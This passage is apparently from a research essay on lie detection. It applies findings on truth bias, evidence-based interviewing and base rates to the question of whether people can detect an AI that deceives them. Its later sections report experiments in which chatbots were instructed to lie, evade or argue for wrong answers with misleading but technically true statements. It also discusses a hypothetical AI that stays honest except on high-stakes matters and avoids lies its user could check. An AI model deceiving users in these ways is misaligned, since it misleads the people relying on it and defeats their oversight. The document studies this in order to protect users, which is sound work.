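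Even ordinary facts, such as where a crime took place and what the thief took, helped people judge statements about it. Blair and his co-authors describe three ways such facts expose a lie. A statement may contradict something the listener knows. It may conflict with how people normally behave or with what is physically possible. Or the case may have its own revealing pattern, as when money keeps disappearing from a company except during one employee's holidays.

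Familiarity with a subject seems to help in a similar way. Social Science Space reports an experiment in which students were close to chance on most interviews but 69 percent accurate on interviews about issues on their own campus. Someone who knows the place can picture what the speaker describes and notice if it could not have happened that way.

These results need some discounting. Street (2015), in *ALIED*, points out that the extra information in Blair's experiments helped only when the researchers encouraged judges to attend to it. The researchers also did the hardest part for the judges by giving them facts that were true and bore on the lie. A person outside the laboratory has to find facts, pick out the relevant ones and decide whether to trust the source.

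Charles Bond, Masip and two colleagues tested what happens when judges know a speaker's motive. They let people choose whether to lie or tell the truth, but one choice meant staring at a clock for fifteen minutes, while the other let them leave at once. Everybody took the easy option, so an observer who knew which option that was could tell who was lying.

The researchers then showed other people the instructions each speaker had received, a silent video of the speaker, or both. Judges were right 97 percent of the time with the instructions alone and 51 percent, about chance, with the video alone. Judges with both were right 76 percent of the time, 21 points lower than with the instructions alone. A judge who went by the speaker's incentive in 54 percent of cases and by the speaker's appearance in the rest would score about the same.

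Real motives are seldom so decisive. Most people who would gain from a lie still tell the truth some of the time, but the researchers had arranged that nobody did here. The drop from 97 to 76 percent is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that people with good evidence may still let a speaker's manner override it. If the makers of a deceptive AI chose its manner to inspire trust, this effect could matter as much as whether evidence exists.

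### Questions that draw out evidence

A listener who has no evidence can sometimes get it by asking questions that produce different information from a liar than from an honest person. Simply asking more questions does not help. Levine's research on the "probing effect" shows that observers are more likely to believe someone who has been questioned than someone who gives the same answer without questioning, but their judgments are no more accurate.

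To study this, Levine's laboratory needed lies that people chose to tell. An article from the National Communication Association sets out three conditions for a realistic experiment: the researchers must know the truth, the participants must decide for themselves whether to lie, and they must care whether they are believed. Most experiments do not meet all three. At Michigan State University, Levine's group invited people to a supposed study of teamwork and paired each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Each pair played a quiz game and had a chance to cheat, and an interviewer later asked about it.

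In 2014 Levine, David Clare and others reported that one expert interviewer in this setting questioned 33 people and judged all of them correctly. Five other experts conducted 89 interviews and were right about cheating in 98 percent of them. Students who only watched recordings were 79 percent accurate on the first expert's interviews and 94 percent accurate on a sample of the others. These students were as passive as the judges in standard experiments, but they heard more revealing answers because of the questions the experts had asked.

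The scores are very high, but they come from favourable conditions. Even 33 correct judgments out of 33 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9 percent. More seriously, the experts knew what kind of misconduct was possible, and it was always the same kind. A detective often does not know whether a crime took place, and someone asking an AI for investment advice may not know what it could be lying about.

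Interviewers can also expose a lie by comparing two people's accounts. Aldert Vrij and colleagues had twenty pairs of people commit a mock theft and twenty pairs eat lunch together in a restaurant, and all of them then claimed to have been at lunch. The guilty pairs had ten minutes to agree on a story, and their answers to predictable questions matched as well as those of the innocent pairs. But when the interviewers asked each suspect to sketch the restaurant, the guilty pairs' drawings matched less well. A statistical formula based on how well the drawings matched correctly classified 80 percent of the innocent pairs and 75 percent of the guilty ones. Because a formula achieved this accuracy, an interviewer might do better or worse with the same drawings.

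Trying to expose liars by making lying harder has been less successful. Vrij's group also asked suspects to tell their story backwards, expecting this to overload those who were making it up. Fifty-five British police officers who watched the interviews were right 58 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when suspects told the story in order. Comparing accounts does not depend on lying being difficult, so it is more likely than this method to work on a chatbot.

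### Holding the evidence back

Some police manuals advise officers to begin an interview by telling the suspect what evidence they have, in the hope of frightening him into a confession. Pär Anders Granhag, Leif Strömwall and Maria Hartwig developed a technique called the strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer withholds the evidence at first. Masip and Herrero illustrate it with a man whose fingerprints are found in a murder victim's flat. If the interviewer mentions the fingerprints first, the man can say that he knew the victim and used to visit her. If the interviewer doesn't mention them and the man thinks he left no trace, he may deny ever having been there, and the interviewer knows he is lying.

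The interview runs through five steps:

1. The interviewer studies the file for incriminating facts, especially ones the suspect is unlikely to know that the police have.
2. The suspect describes freely what he was doing at the time.
3. The interviewer asks specific questions, some of which touch on the hidden facts.
4. The interviewer repeats the account back, so that the suspect can correct it and is then committed to it.
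5. The interviewer reveals the evidence and asks the suspect to explain any contradictions.

The method relies on guilty and innocent people behaving differently. Guilty people avoid mentioning anything that places them near the crime, while innocent people tend to volunteer the truth because they expect it to come out.

In 2005, Hartwig and her colleagues tested whether lies are easier to detect when interviewers hold back their evidence until the end. Thirty-three people committed a mock crime and 25 did not, but the same evidence (two witnesses and some fingerprints) pointed to all of them. Interviewers revealed the evidence either at the start or at the end, and 116 observers watched the recordings. The observers were right about who was lying 43 percent of the time when the evidence came first and 62 percent when it came last. The share of lies they caught rose from 41 to 68 percent.

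A year later the team trained 41 police recruits in the technique and compared them with 41 untrained recruits. Each recruit interviewed one suspect, and half of the 82 suspects were guilty of a mock crime. The trained recruits were right 85 percent of the time, for both liars and truth-tellers, and the untrained recruits 56 percent of the time. In both groups, guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, and the difference was larger with trained interviewers. But only the trained recruits were significantly more likely to judge someone a liar because of such contradictions.

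With 41 interviews in each group, the 85 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points, but even the bottom of that range is well above 56 percent. In 2014 Hartwig, Granhag and Timothy Luke pooled the research and confirmed that suspects contradict the evidence more when the interviewer withholds it at the start. This supports the explanation of how the technique works, but it doesn't confirm the 85 percent because it concerns what suspects say, not how accurately interviewers detect lies. Researchers also disagree about whether to reveal all the evidence at the end or release it gradually during the interview. In all these studies the evidence was genuine. An honest suspect who misremembers, or whom a witness has mistaken for someone else, would also contradict the evidence.

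### Street's adaptive account

If people can use evidence well, it is odd that they show a truth bias in experiments that give them none. In Chris Street's Adaptive Lie Detector account (ALIED), the bias is a sensible guess.

Street distinguishes information about a particular statement, such as a confession or a photograph that contradicts it, from general expectations, such as the belief that most people are honest, that salespeople often lie or that a certain friend rarely does. He calls these general expectations "context", a narrower use of the word than Levine's. He claims that people rely on information about the particular statement when it is good, and rely more on general expectations as that information gets weaker. Sánchez and colleagues count nearly all the outside evidence in their diaries as information about the particular statement.

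In the standard experiment, where cues are weak, people rely mostly on general expectations. Most people have found that others usually tell them the truth, so they lean towards answering "truth", which does not improve their accuracy when half of the statements are lies. Levine's theory instead treats belief as an automatic starting point.

Some evidence supports Street's account. In his experiments, judges who could answer "unsure" showed a smaller truth bias, as expected if the bias is partly guesswork. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to err towards judging people dishonest. Street also cites experiments in which, when the situation suggested lying, people disbelieved statements as quickly and easily as they believed them. That is hard to explain if belief always comes first.

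Street admits that his account does not explain how people combine several pieces of information about the same statement. Judges in Bond's clock experiment had to do this with one perfect indicator and one useless one, and they let the useless one mislead them. Street speculates that behaviour may be more vivid than an abstract incentive. He also acknowledges that an adaptive judgment can be badly wrong when a person's general expectation does not match the situation.

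An AI system could produce such a mismatch. Someone who has received hundreds of correct answers about recipes and spelling has good reason to expect the system to be reliable in general. That expectation is little use on the one subject where the system has an incentive to mislead, but Street's account predicts that the person will rely on it heavily if the wording of the answers reveals nothing. Street recommends that people who lack good evidence say they are unsure.

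### How much more evidence is worth

A likelihood ratio puts these results on a common scale. It is the rate at which a warning sign appears with lies divided by the rate at which it appears with truths. A sign with a ratio of 1 is worthless, because it appears equally often with both. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges labeled 47 percent of lies and 39 percent of truths as lies, so a verdict of "lie" has a ratio of 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2.

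The table compares this with some of the experiments above and with an invented example in which a check against records flags 80 percent of lies and 5 percent of true statements.

| Warning sign | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge says "lie" | 47% | 39% | 1.2 |
| Observer says "lie" after an interview with late evidence | 68% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Judge with facts about the situation says "lie" | 75% | 26% | 2.9 |
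| Recruit trained to hold back evidence says "lie" | 85% | 15% | 5.7 |
| Invented record check raises a flag | 80% | 5% | 16 |

Multiplying a ratio by the odds of a lie before the warning gives the odds after it. If the odds start even, an unaided judge's verdict of "lie" raises them to 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55 percent. A flag from the record check raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent.

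The record check is also informative when it raises no warning. It passes 20 percent of lies and 95 percent of truths, so when a statement passes, the chance that it is a lie falls from 50 percent to 17 percent. When an unaided judge calls a statement truthful, that chance falls only to about 46 percent.

Unaided judges respond to the same demeanour, so their errors are not independent, and agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. If their errors were independent, about fifteen judges who all said "lie" would match one flag from the record check, because multiplying about fifteen factors of 1.2 gives 16.

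The ratio of 16 depends heavily on the check flagging only 5 percent of truths. If the records were a little less accurate and the check flagged 10 percent of truths, the ratio would halve. Missed lies affect the ratio less, though they matter a great deal to the people who believe them. A check that caught only 40 percent of lies would still have a ratio of 16 if it flagged 2.5 percent of truths.

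### What has to hold for an AI

None of the experiments above involved an AI deceiver, so applying their results to one requires justification. Evidence protected people in these studies because it existed, was accessible, arrived in time to be useful, and was hard for the liar to fake. It would have to meet the same four conditions to protect people from a deceptive AI.

Some claims can be checked against evidence. If a coding system says it ran a set of tests, a user can look for a record on the machine. But if a chatbot recommends one of two equally priced insurance policies and says it has no preference between the companies, no receipt or witness can settle whether that is true. Knowledge of motives could help, as it did in the clock experiment, but an AI's incentives come partly from its training, and users usually cannot find out what that training rewarded.

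Users may be unable to get the evidence that would expose a chatbot's lie. The students in the diary study could ask a sister or look at a photograph, and the police recruits had a case file. A chatbot user may lack access to the relevant database, or the knowledge to understand it. In one replication, mutual acquaintances exposed more than a third of the lies. The closest equivalents for a chatbot are other users, along with journalists and researchers who test the system and publish what they find.

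Evidence may also arrive too late, as the pessimist stresses. But an AI system, unlike a human liar, talks to a very large number of people, which helps the optimist's case. When one user exposes a lie, that can protect everyone who later asks the same question, if they hear about it and the system keeps telling the same lie.

Everyday liars rarely forge evidence. The woman who says she is studying does not doctor the photographs from the party, and could not easily do so if her friends took them. Whether evidence stays useful against a system that can produce convincing documents and images is a separate question. But a liar can also weaken evidence without forging it. In the 2005 experiment on timing, suspects who heard what evidence the police had could fit their stories around it. An AI assistant that can read its user's email and files may know most of what the user could check, and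 can avoid lying about those things.

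## The case that trusting by default works while lies are rare

A good record check makes a lie 94 percent likely if a lie and the truth were equally likely beforehand. In ordinary life they rarely are, because most of what people hear is true. Timothy Levine therefore argues that believing other people is a sound policy as long as few of them lie, and that people miss many lies in the laboratory because of a trusting habit that serves them well elsewhere.

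### Belief first, suspicion on a trigger

Levine recalls on his website that he first saw truth bias as flawed or lazy thinking and blamed it for people's poor scores at detecting lies. In an experiment published in 1990, he and Steven McCornack encouraged participants to suspect they might hear lies, but the participants still leaned towards belief. He later came to see the habit as useful, and chose the word "default" for his theory partly because "bias" sounds like a fault.

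In his 2014 paper, Levine defines the truth-default as a passive presumption of honesty. A listener may never consider that the speaker could be lying, or may consider it, find too little evidence and go back to believing. Deciding that someone has lied is usually deliberate and based on evidence. So people usually believe a statement without judging whether it is honest.

Lie detection experiments cannot show how people judge honesty unprompted, because asking "Is this a lie?" puts the idea into the judge's head. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that people who get no such prompt detect almost no lies as they hear them. His favourite example is the confederate, a research assistant who poses as another participant in an experiment. Psychologists often use confederates, and the real participants catch this lie at a rate close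 to zero, far below the 47 percent for prompted judges. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, likewise starts from a finding that people in typical deception experiments seldom ask themselves whether a speaker is honest unless a researcher raises the question.

Something has to break the default before a listener starts to doubt. Levine calls such an event a trigger, and the main ones are:

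- a motive to lie, as when a salesman on commission praises a car
- a manner that strikes the listener as dishonest
- a statement that contradicts itself or something the listener already knows
- a warning from somebody else.

An experiment on accusations of sexual harassment shows how the motive trigger works. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* reports that most participants who knew nothing about the background believed all three statements they read. Telling people that the accuser had no motive to lie did not change this, presumably because they had already assumed as much. Telling them that she had a motive lowered belief, unless the statement scored high on a checklist that psychologists use to judge quality by features such as detail and coherence. A language model can easily produce both, so knowing about a motive may do less to put readers on guard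 when a model wrote the statement.

Becoming suspicious does not by itself make a listener a good judge of honesty. Levine expects quick, intuitive judgments to rely on the speaker's demeanour, which helps only when speakers look as honest as they are. Thinking carefully about what the speaker said works better if the listener knows enough about the situation to test it.

Chris Street's rival account holds that truth bias is a reasonable guess from experience. If people lean towards "truth" because they think most people are honest, those who trust others more should answer "truth" more often. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes three preregistered studies that looked for this link and did not find it. The result fits a default to truth better than a guess from experience, but only loosely, because a general disposition to trust people is not the same as an estimate of how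 many lies a particular experiment contains.

### A few people tell most of the lies

Trusting by default works only if lies are rare, so Levine needs evidence about how often people lie. The older evidence seemed to count against him. In diary studies, people told one or two lies a day on average, and some writers concluded that everyone lies every day.

The average number of lies told per day overstates how often most people lie, because a small group of heavy liars raises it. *A few prolific liars in Japan* (Daiku, Serota and Levine, 2021) reviews a survey that asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. About 60 percent reported none, three-quarters reported fewer than the average, and 5.3 percent accounted for half of all the lies reported.

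The researchers then asked 305 students at two Japanese universities the same questions. The students reported an average of 2.96 lies each, but the median was one and the most common answer was zero. The 11.1 percent who reported six or more lies accounted for 59.3 percent of the total, or about 16 lies each, compared with 1.4 for everyone else. About half of the students had little confidence in their count. Without them, the pattern was weaker, but 7.2 percent of students still told 47.2 percent of the lies. Levine (2025), in *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)*, lists a later paper that reports the same long tail in seven studies from five continents.

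All these figures are self-reports, and a habitual liar may not answer such a survey honestly. They also count lies per person, while the base rate is the share of statements that are lies. If someone makes 200 statements a day and two are lies, the base rate is 1 percent, and it is lower still for the majority who tell no lies on most days. Nobody has a good count of how many statements people make, but they would have to make very few for a tenth of them to be lies.

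Prolific liars make it easier to know whom to distrust, because a person who lies sixteen times a day leaves evidence, and friends and colleagues eventually warn each other. However, *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* found that prolific liars consider themselves good at lying. They may be wrong, but they probably wouldn't think so if everybody caught them.

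People could lie more than they do and get away with it. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students at the University of California San Diego each recorded one true and one false account of a news event, with a reward for being believed. The students expected viewers to believe the true videos 67 percent of the time and the false ones 51 percent, but viewers were not much better than chance at telling them apart. If people generally overestimate the risk of being caught, that error helps keep lies rare. An AI system that learns from how its audience responds would be less likely to make the same mistake.

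### The Park-Levine formula

Hee Sun Park and Levine put the effect of the base rate into a simple formula:

accuracy = share of truths × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies.

People judge truths correctly more often than lies, which Levine calls the veracity effect, so their overall accuracy depends on the share of statements that are true. Bond and DePaulo's judges were right about 61 percent of truths and 47 percent of lies. If one statement in ten is a lie, their accuracy is 0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47 = 59.6 percent. With the same ability, they would score 54 percent when half the statements are lies and 48.4 percent when nine in ten are. The famous 54 percent figure is therefore partly a result of the researchers' decision to make half the statements lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalysed Bond and DePaulo's data, concentrating on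 truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of the even split.

A rise from 54 to 59.6 percent is a weak defence of human judgment, and the formula caps these judges at 61 percent even if nobody lies. The defence is much stronger for people who are not judging at all. A listener in the truth-default state believes everything, so his accuracy equals the share of honest statements. This is why *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* can say that accuracy will be near 100 percent in a setting with very little deception.

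The table compares the two kinds of listener. Its last column gives the chance that a judge who calls a statement a lie is right.

| Share of lies | Accuracy of a judge (61% on truths, 47% on lies) | Accuracy of someone who believes everything | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.9% | 99% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 59.6% | 90% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 50% | 54.7% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 10% | 91.6% |

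Believing every statement is more accurate than judging each one until lies make up about 45 percent of statements. In the usual experiment, half the statements are lies, which gives unaided judgment a slight advantage that it lacks in most of ordinary life.

The calculation assumes that the proportion of lies doesn't affect judges' accuracy on truths or on lies. But people who noticed that nine statements in ten were lies would presumably become more suspicious and do better than 48.4 percent.

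### What suspicion costs

The last column of the table shows what happens when people with ordinary lie-detection ability look for lies. If 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, judges catch 47 of them but also label 351 of the 900 true statements (39 percent) as lies. Only about 12 percent of their 398 accusations are correct.

Better evidence helps, but it also works less well when lies are rare. The hypothetical record check from the previous section flags 80 percent of lies and 5 percent of truths. If one in ten of 1,000 statements is a lie, it flags 80 lies and 45 truths, so a flag is right 64 percent of the time. If one in a hundred is a lie, it flags 8 lies and about 50 truths, so a flag is right only 14 percent of the time. When lies are that rare, a flag is a reason to look further but a poor basis for an accusation.

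Levine also reports that becoming more suspicious does not improve overall accuracy, because people catch more lies but disbelieve more truths, and the two effects roughly cancel. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) report that participants put in a distrustful frame of mind even rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in another. The researchers think distrust makes people reason consciously from false beliefs about how liars behave.

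Levine doubts that finding, because the usual false cues, such as averted gaze, are nearly useless but no more common in truth-tellers than in liars. Relying on them should move accuracy towards chance but not past it. He suggests that a few unusual speakers more likely caused an effect this large. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, restate the finding and cite earlier evidence that conscious thought can hinder lie detection. Even on Levine's milder reading, general suspicion does not improve accuracy when lies and truths are equally common, and it lowers accuracy considerably when lies are rare.

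These costs probably do not fall evenly. In *The truth-default is ubiquitous, but some people experience it more than others*, Markowitz, Serota and Levine (2024) used survey data from 116,914 Americans and found that most feel trusted. Men, members of minorities and people with less education or income were less likely to feel trusted.

Accuracy counts every mistake as equal, though, and mistakes differ in what they cost. Let p be the chance that a statement is a lie, D the loss from believing a lie, and W the loss from disbelieving a truth. Believing is the better policy as long as p × D is smaller than (1 − p) × W, which means as long as

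p < W / (W + D).

If believing a lie and doubting a truth do equal harm, believing is the better policy until half of all statements are lies. Suppose instead that a clerk receives requests for bank transfers, and that paying a fraudster loses £10,000 while holding up an honest request costs £20 in time. The threshold falls to 20/10,020, or about 0.2 percent, so one fraud in 500 requests is enough to justify checking every one. Levine limits his claim accordingly. He says that trust is advantageous where most communication is honest and being duped does little harm, and that suspicion helps where deception is "pervasive or pernicious".

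The share of lies can also rise as people become more trusting. *The evolution of deception* models a population of people who cooperate, deceive or investigate each other, and assumes that deceivers succeed more easily when trust is high and less easily once signs of deception spread. Among people, reputation and punishment limit lying, as does the mistaken fear of discovery that the San Diego students showed.

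### One speaker with very many listeners

Levine developed the theory for communication between people, and several of the facts that make it worthwhile to trust other people may not hold for an AI model.

A model has far more listeners than any person. If one gives a hundred million answers a day and lies in one of every 100,000, it tells 1,000 lies a day, many more than the 150 reported by the most prolific liar in the Japanese survey. Yet a user who asks it twenty questions a day will get a lie only about once every fourteen years. By the Park-Levine formula, a user who believes every answer will be right 99.999 percent of the time. Whether that policy is wise depends on what the lie is about, because a single lie about a medicine or a life's savings could do enough harm to justify fourteen years of checking.

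A model's lies may also be correlated across its copies, because every copy has the same training. If 10,000 people each consult a different human financial adviser, and 1 percent of advisers are crooked, about 100 clients lose money. Some of them complain, and newspapers and regulators then give everyone else a trigger for suspicion. If all 10,000 people instead consult copies of one model that has a 1 percent chance of a hidden tendency to mislead, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody loses money, but otherwise all of them may. Each client faces the same odds in both cases, and so has the same reason to trust. But in the second case there may be no early victims to warn the rest, and a client who asks another copy for a second opinion is likely to get the same lie.

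The same correlation helps listeners once somebody exposes the lie, because the exposure discredits every copy at once.

The hardest case for the truth-default is a system that has been honest so far but will lie when it matters. By a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, someone who checks 300 answers and finds no lies can be 95 percent confident that the rate of lies is below 3/300, or 1 percent. But the rule assumes that later questions resemble the ones already checked. A system that lies only about the safety of its maker's product could have a tiny overall rate of lies and still lie every time that subject comes up.

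The user then has no experience that would trigger suspicion. They see no motive to lie, have caught no contradiction, and know nobody whom the system has misled. Even a bad record might not make them suspicious. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their trust to an assistant's record only when they learned the correct answers.

This doesn't show that users should distrust everything an AI tells them, because if its lies are rare, distrusting everything would cause more errors than trusting everything. Levine recommends selective suspicion. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) advises interviewers to ignore demeanor, learn about the situation before asking questions, check whatever details they can, and revise their opinion as facts come in. If an AI might lie only on important matters, users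 would have to be suspicious whenever the matter is important, since nothing in the system's behaviour or history would give them a reason to be.

There is some evidence that distrust leads people to check claims for themselves. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, participants who trusted the system less used the underlying evidence more, and those who trusted it more followed its recommendations more often. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The link between distrust and using the evidence was fairly weak, and the experiment showed participants the evidence, which a chatbot often does not do.

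### Vigilance instead of a default

Some cognitive scientists think people are more careful than Levine allows. In 2010 Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed that humans have a capacity for "epistemic vigilance", which means evaluating what others tell them before accepting it. They argued from evolution that if listening had regularly harmed listeners, people would have stopped listening and communication would have died out. Since communication survived, they concluded, people must have ways of filtering out most harmful messages.

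Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, developed the idea in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are much less gullible than commonly thought. They weigh whether a claim is plausible given what they already believe, whether the speaker is competent, and whether the speaker's interests match their own. They resist especially strongly when accepting a message would leave them worse off.

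Both theories expect people to believe most of what they hear, but they disagree about what happens when nothing seems wrong. Levine holds that a listener in the default state doesn't check at all, while the vigilance view holds that he always runs a light check. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes this check as a fast appraisal that determines whether slower scrutiny begins. A fast appraisal that usually finds nothing would be hard to tell apart from a default that waits for a trigger. Levine would also accept the paper's point that a reader with too little vigilance absorbs the source's errors, while one with too much wastes time on sound claims.

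The disagreement matters more when the liar may be an AI. If people constantly check a claim's plausibility and the speaker's competence and interests, they have some protection even from a liar who gives them no particular reason for suspicion. But a fluent AI can make a false claim plausible, is competent on most subjects, and has interests that are hard to see. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites research in which fluent answers often reduced people's vigilance, though vigilance could also catch biased or incoherent answers. *A race to belief* (2025) suggests that people come to trust AI quickly and with little vigilance on factual questions, but favour other humans on social ones.

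### When AI persuaders asked for money

Mercier's claim about costly messages can be tested experimentally, and the strongest recent evidence comes from AI systems that asked people for money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 2,888 people had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked with a commercial AI model, some with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

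People who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked with a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The AI's effect was roughly three times as large.

None of this was deception in the sense that matters for lie detection. Persuasion means changing what people think or do, and true statements can do that. The researchers had instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and a donor who gives to a real charity after hearing accurate facts has not been fooled. The result does challenge the idea that people resist messages that ask them to give something up.

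Mercier could reasonably reply that the money was a small windfall, the charity was respectable, and giving to it may not feel like a loss. A request for a month's wages might meet the resistance he describes. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they found no effect of the earlier conversation on what people gave. In the companion studies of political opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale just after the conversation to 1.9 points between five and ten months later.

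Other results from the same experiments are harder for the vigilance view to explain. In the studies of political opinion, the researchers extracted the checkable claims from a large sample of conversations and checked them with an automated web search. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were associated with changed opinions, and with the feeling of having learned a lot, about as closely as accurate claims were. The automated check will have made mistakes, which would weaken any correlation, but listeners who weighed plausibility well should still have produced a stronger one.

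The AI was probably more persuasive than human debaters because it said more. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for elite competitive debaters. It made around 37 checkable claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to weigh each claim carefully. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of claims a persuader made predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims did.

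False claims in these conversations may have been honest errors, so the correlation of 0.05 measures how well people notice falsehood, intentional or not. A deceptive system could still exploit this weakness. Its effect on people's opinions can fade over several months, but that would not always protect its victims, because a bank transfer, for example, goes through on the day the customer agrees to it.

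## Can people tell when an AI is misleading them?

The AI systems that raised money and changed opinions in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues may have made their false claims by mistake. In a few other experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers instructed an AI to mislead people and measured whether the people noticed.

### Picking the liar out of two chatbots

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game that resembles the classic lie detection experiment. A player reads a short case file, for instance about an insulting email sent from a science festival's official account. The suspects are two chatbots, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One has instructions to always tell the truth. The other committed the offence and may lie about it. The player can ask each chatbot up to four questions and must then shut one off.

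Visitors to an Italian science festival finished 415 sessions of the game over three days. They shut off the guilty chatbot in 235 sessions, or 56.6 percent, with a margin of error of about five points. Players did best on the email case (59.9 percent) and worst on a case where the guilty chatbot impersonates a superhero (46.7 percent), but the differences between cases could be due to chance.

The result looks a little better than the usual 54 percent, but the task was easier. Players knew that exactly one suspect was guilty, so truth bias could not make them let both go, and they could compare the two. In signal detection terms, each chatbot gives the player some impression of dishonesty, and the player picks the one with the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions averages d' and has a standard deviation of √2, because it combines the random variation in both. The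 share of correct choices is therefore Φ(d'/√2), and working backwards from 0.566 gives

d' = √2 × z(0.566) = 1.41 × 0.166 ≈ 0.24.

Bond and DePaulo's average for people judging other people was also 0.24. The margin of error for the festival visitors runs from about 0.06 to 0.41, so the exact match is luck, but they were clearly in the same range. Asking more questions did not help either. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4 percent of the time.

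In 43 percent of sessions, the player asked about a concrete fact, such as a timestamp or an access log. These players were right 52.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.5 percent for everyone else. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, so these questions probably did no harm, but they are unlikely to have helped by more than a few points.

Candussio and colleagues suggest that questions about facts failed because both chatbots knew the shared facts of the case equally well. A factual question exposes a liar when the questioner can check the answer against other evidence. The police recruits who learned to hold back their evidence had a case file whose contents the suspects did not know, but the festival visitors had only a summary that both chatbots had also received. If a player asked what the chatbots were doing at 8:45 that evening, the honest chatbot and the guilty one could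 both say they were running routine system checks. The case was fictional, so the player had no logs to check their answers against.

Other strategies worked no better. In about 65 percent of sessions, players asked both chatbots much the same questions, but this was not significantly related to success. Players who accused a chatbot outright were right 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for those who did not, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The researchers think that some accusers had already made up their minds, and that an accusation lets a chatbot respond with a convincing denial.

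### Traces in the wording

The guilty chatbot did write differently. It hedged with phrases such as "perhaps" or "I don't remember" in 29.8 percent of its replies, compared with 16.6 percent for the honest one. It also put questions back to the player three times as often, and its replies were slightly shorter (71 words versus 75). A simple statistical classifier that used these features and the number of ellipses identified the guilty chatbot in 75.6 percent of sessions (a d' of about 1.0). Even the rule "shut off whichever chatbot wrote less" would have been right 60.8 percent of the time.

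The researchers conclude that players missed the most telling signs because they listened to the chatbots' claims and not their phrasing. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether players' choices varied with the hedging, so some players may have noticed it and given it too little weight. The researchers also fitted the classifier to sessions in which they knew who was guilty, which gave it the same advantage as Hartwig and Bond's formulas for human liars.

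These results seem to contradict the pessimist's assumption in section 2 that an AI gives off few behavioural cues, but the cues may have come from the chatbot's instructions rather than from lying. In the email case, the guilty chatbot's prompt instructed it to "divert without giving a direct answer" if the detective asked how it had sent the message. A chatbot that follows this instruction will be evasive and answer questions with questions. If it had been allowed to lie but not instructed to divert, it could have given a false alibi.

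A classifier trained on one set of lies may also fail on another. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested language models as lie detectors on DEFABEL, a collection that counts a text as deceptive if it contradicts what its writer believes. Many models that had done well on other collections fell to near chance on this one. The study concludes that their earlier success came mostly from quirks of particular data sets. The *RogueAI* classifier had an easier test because the researchers trained and tested it on sessions from the same three cases.

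A more capable model may leave fewer signs that it is misleading people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues used two OpenAI models as advisers that had to argue for assigned answers, many of them wrong. On the questions that both models faced, GPT-4.5 gave up and admitted the right answer in 4.6 percent of the conversations where it argued for a wrong one. The newer GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. It also flattered people in only 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5.

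GPT-5 did make technically true but misleading statements more often, in 84 percent of the conversations where it argued for a wrong answer, up from 66 percent for GPT-4.5. These are hard to spot. Two trained raters who read the transcripts agreed less about them than about anything else they looked for. The comparison covers only two models, which talked to different groups of people (students for GPT-4.5, adults recruited online for GPT-5), but it suggests that the obvious signs of deception become rarer as models improve at following instructions, including instructions to deceive.

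### Advisers with a track record

*RogueAI* asked players to find a liar they knew was there. Jones and his co-authors studied a more ordinary situation, in which someone asks an assistant for advice and gradually learns how good it is.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers had chosen questions that people find difficult, and participants got about half right, as they would by guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered those five again. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct.

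On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant changed sides. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

The table shows the percentage who adopted the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Correct answers revealed? | Participants' confidence beforehand | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
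|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, 123 students | yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, 128 students | no | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
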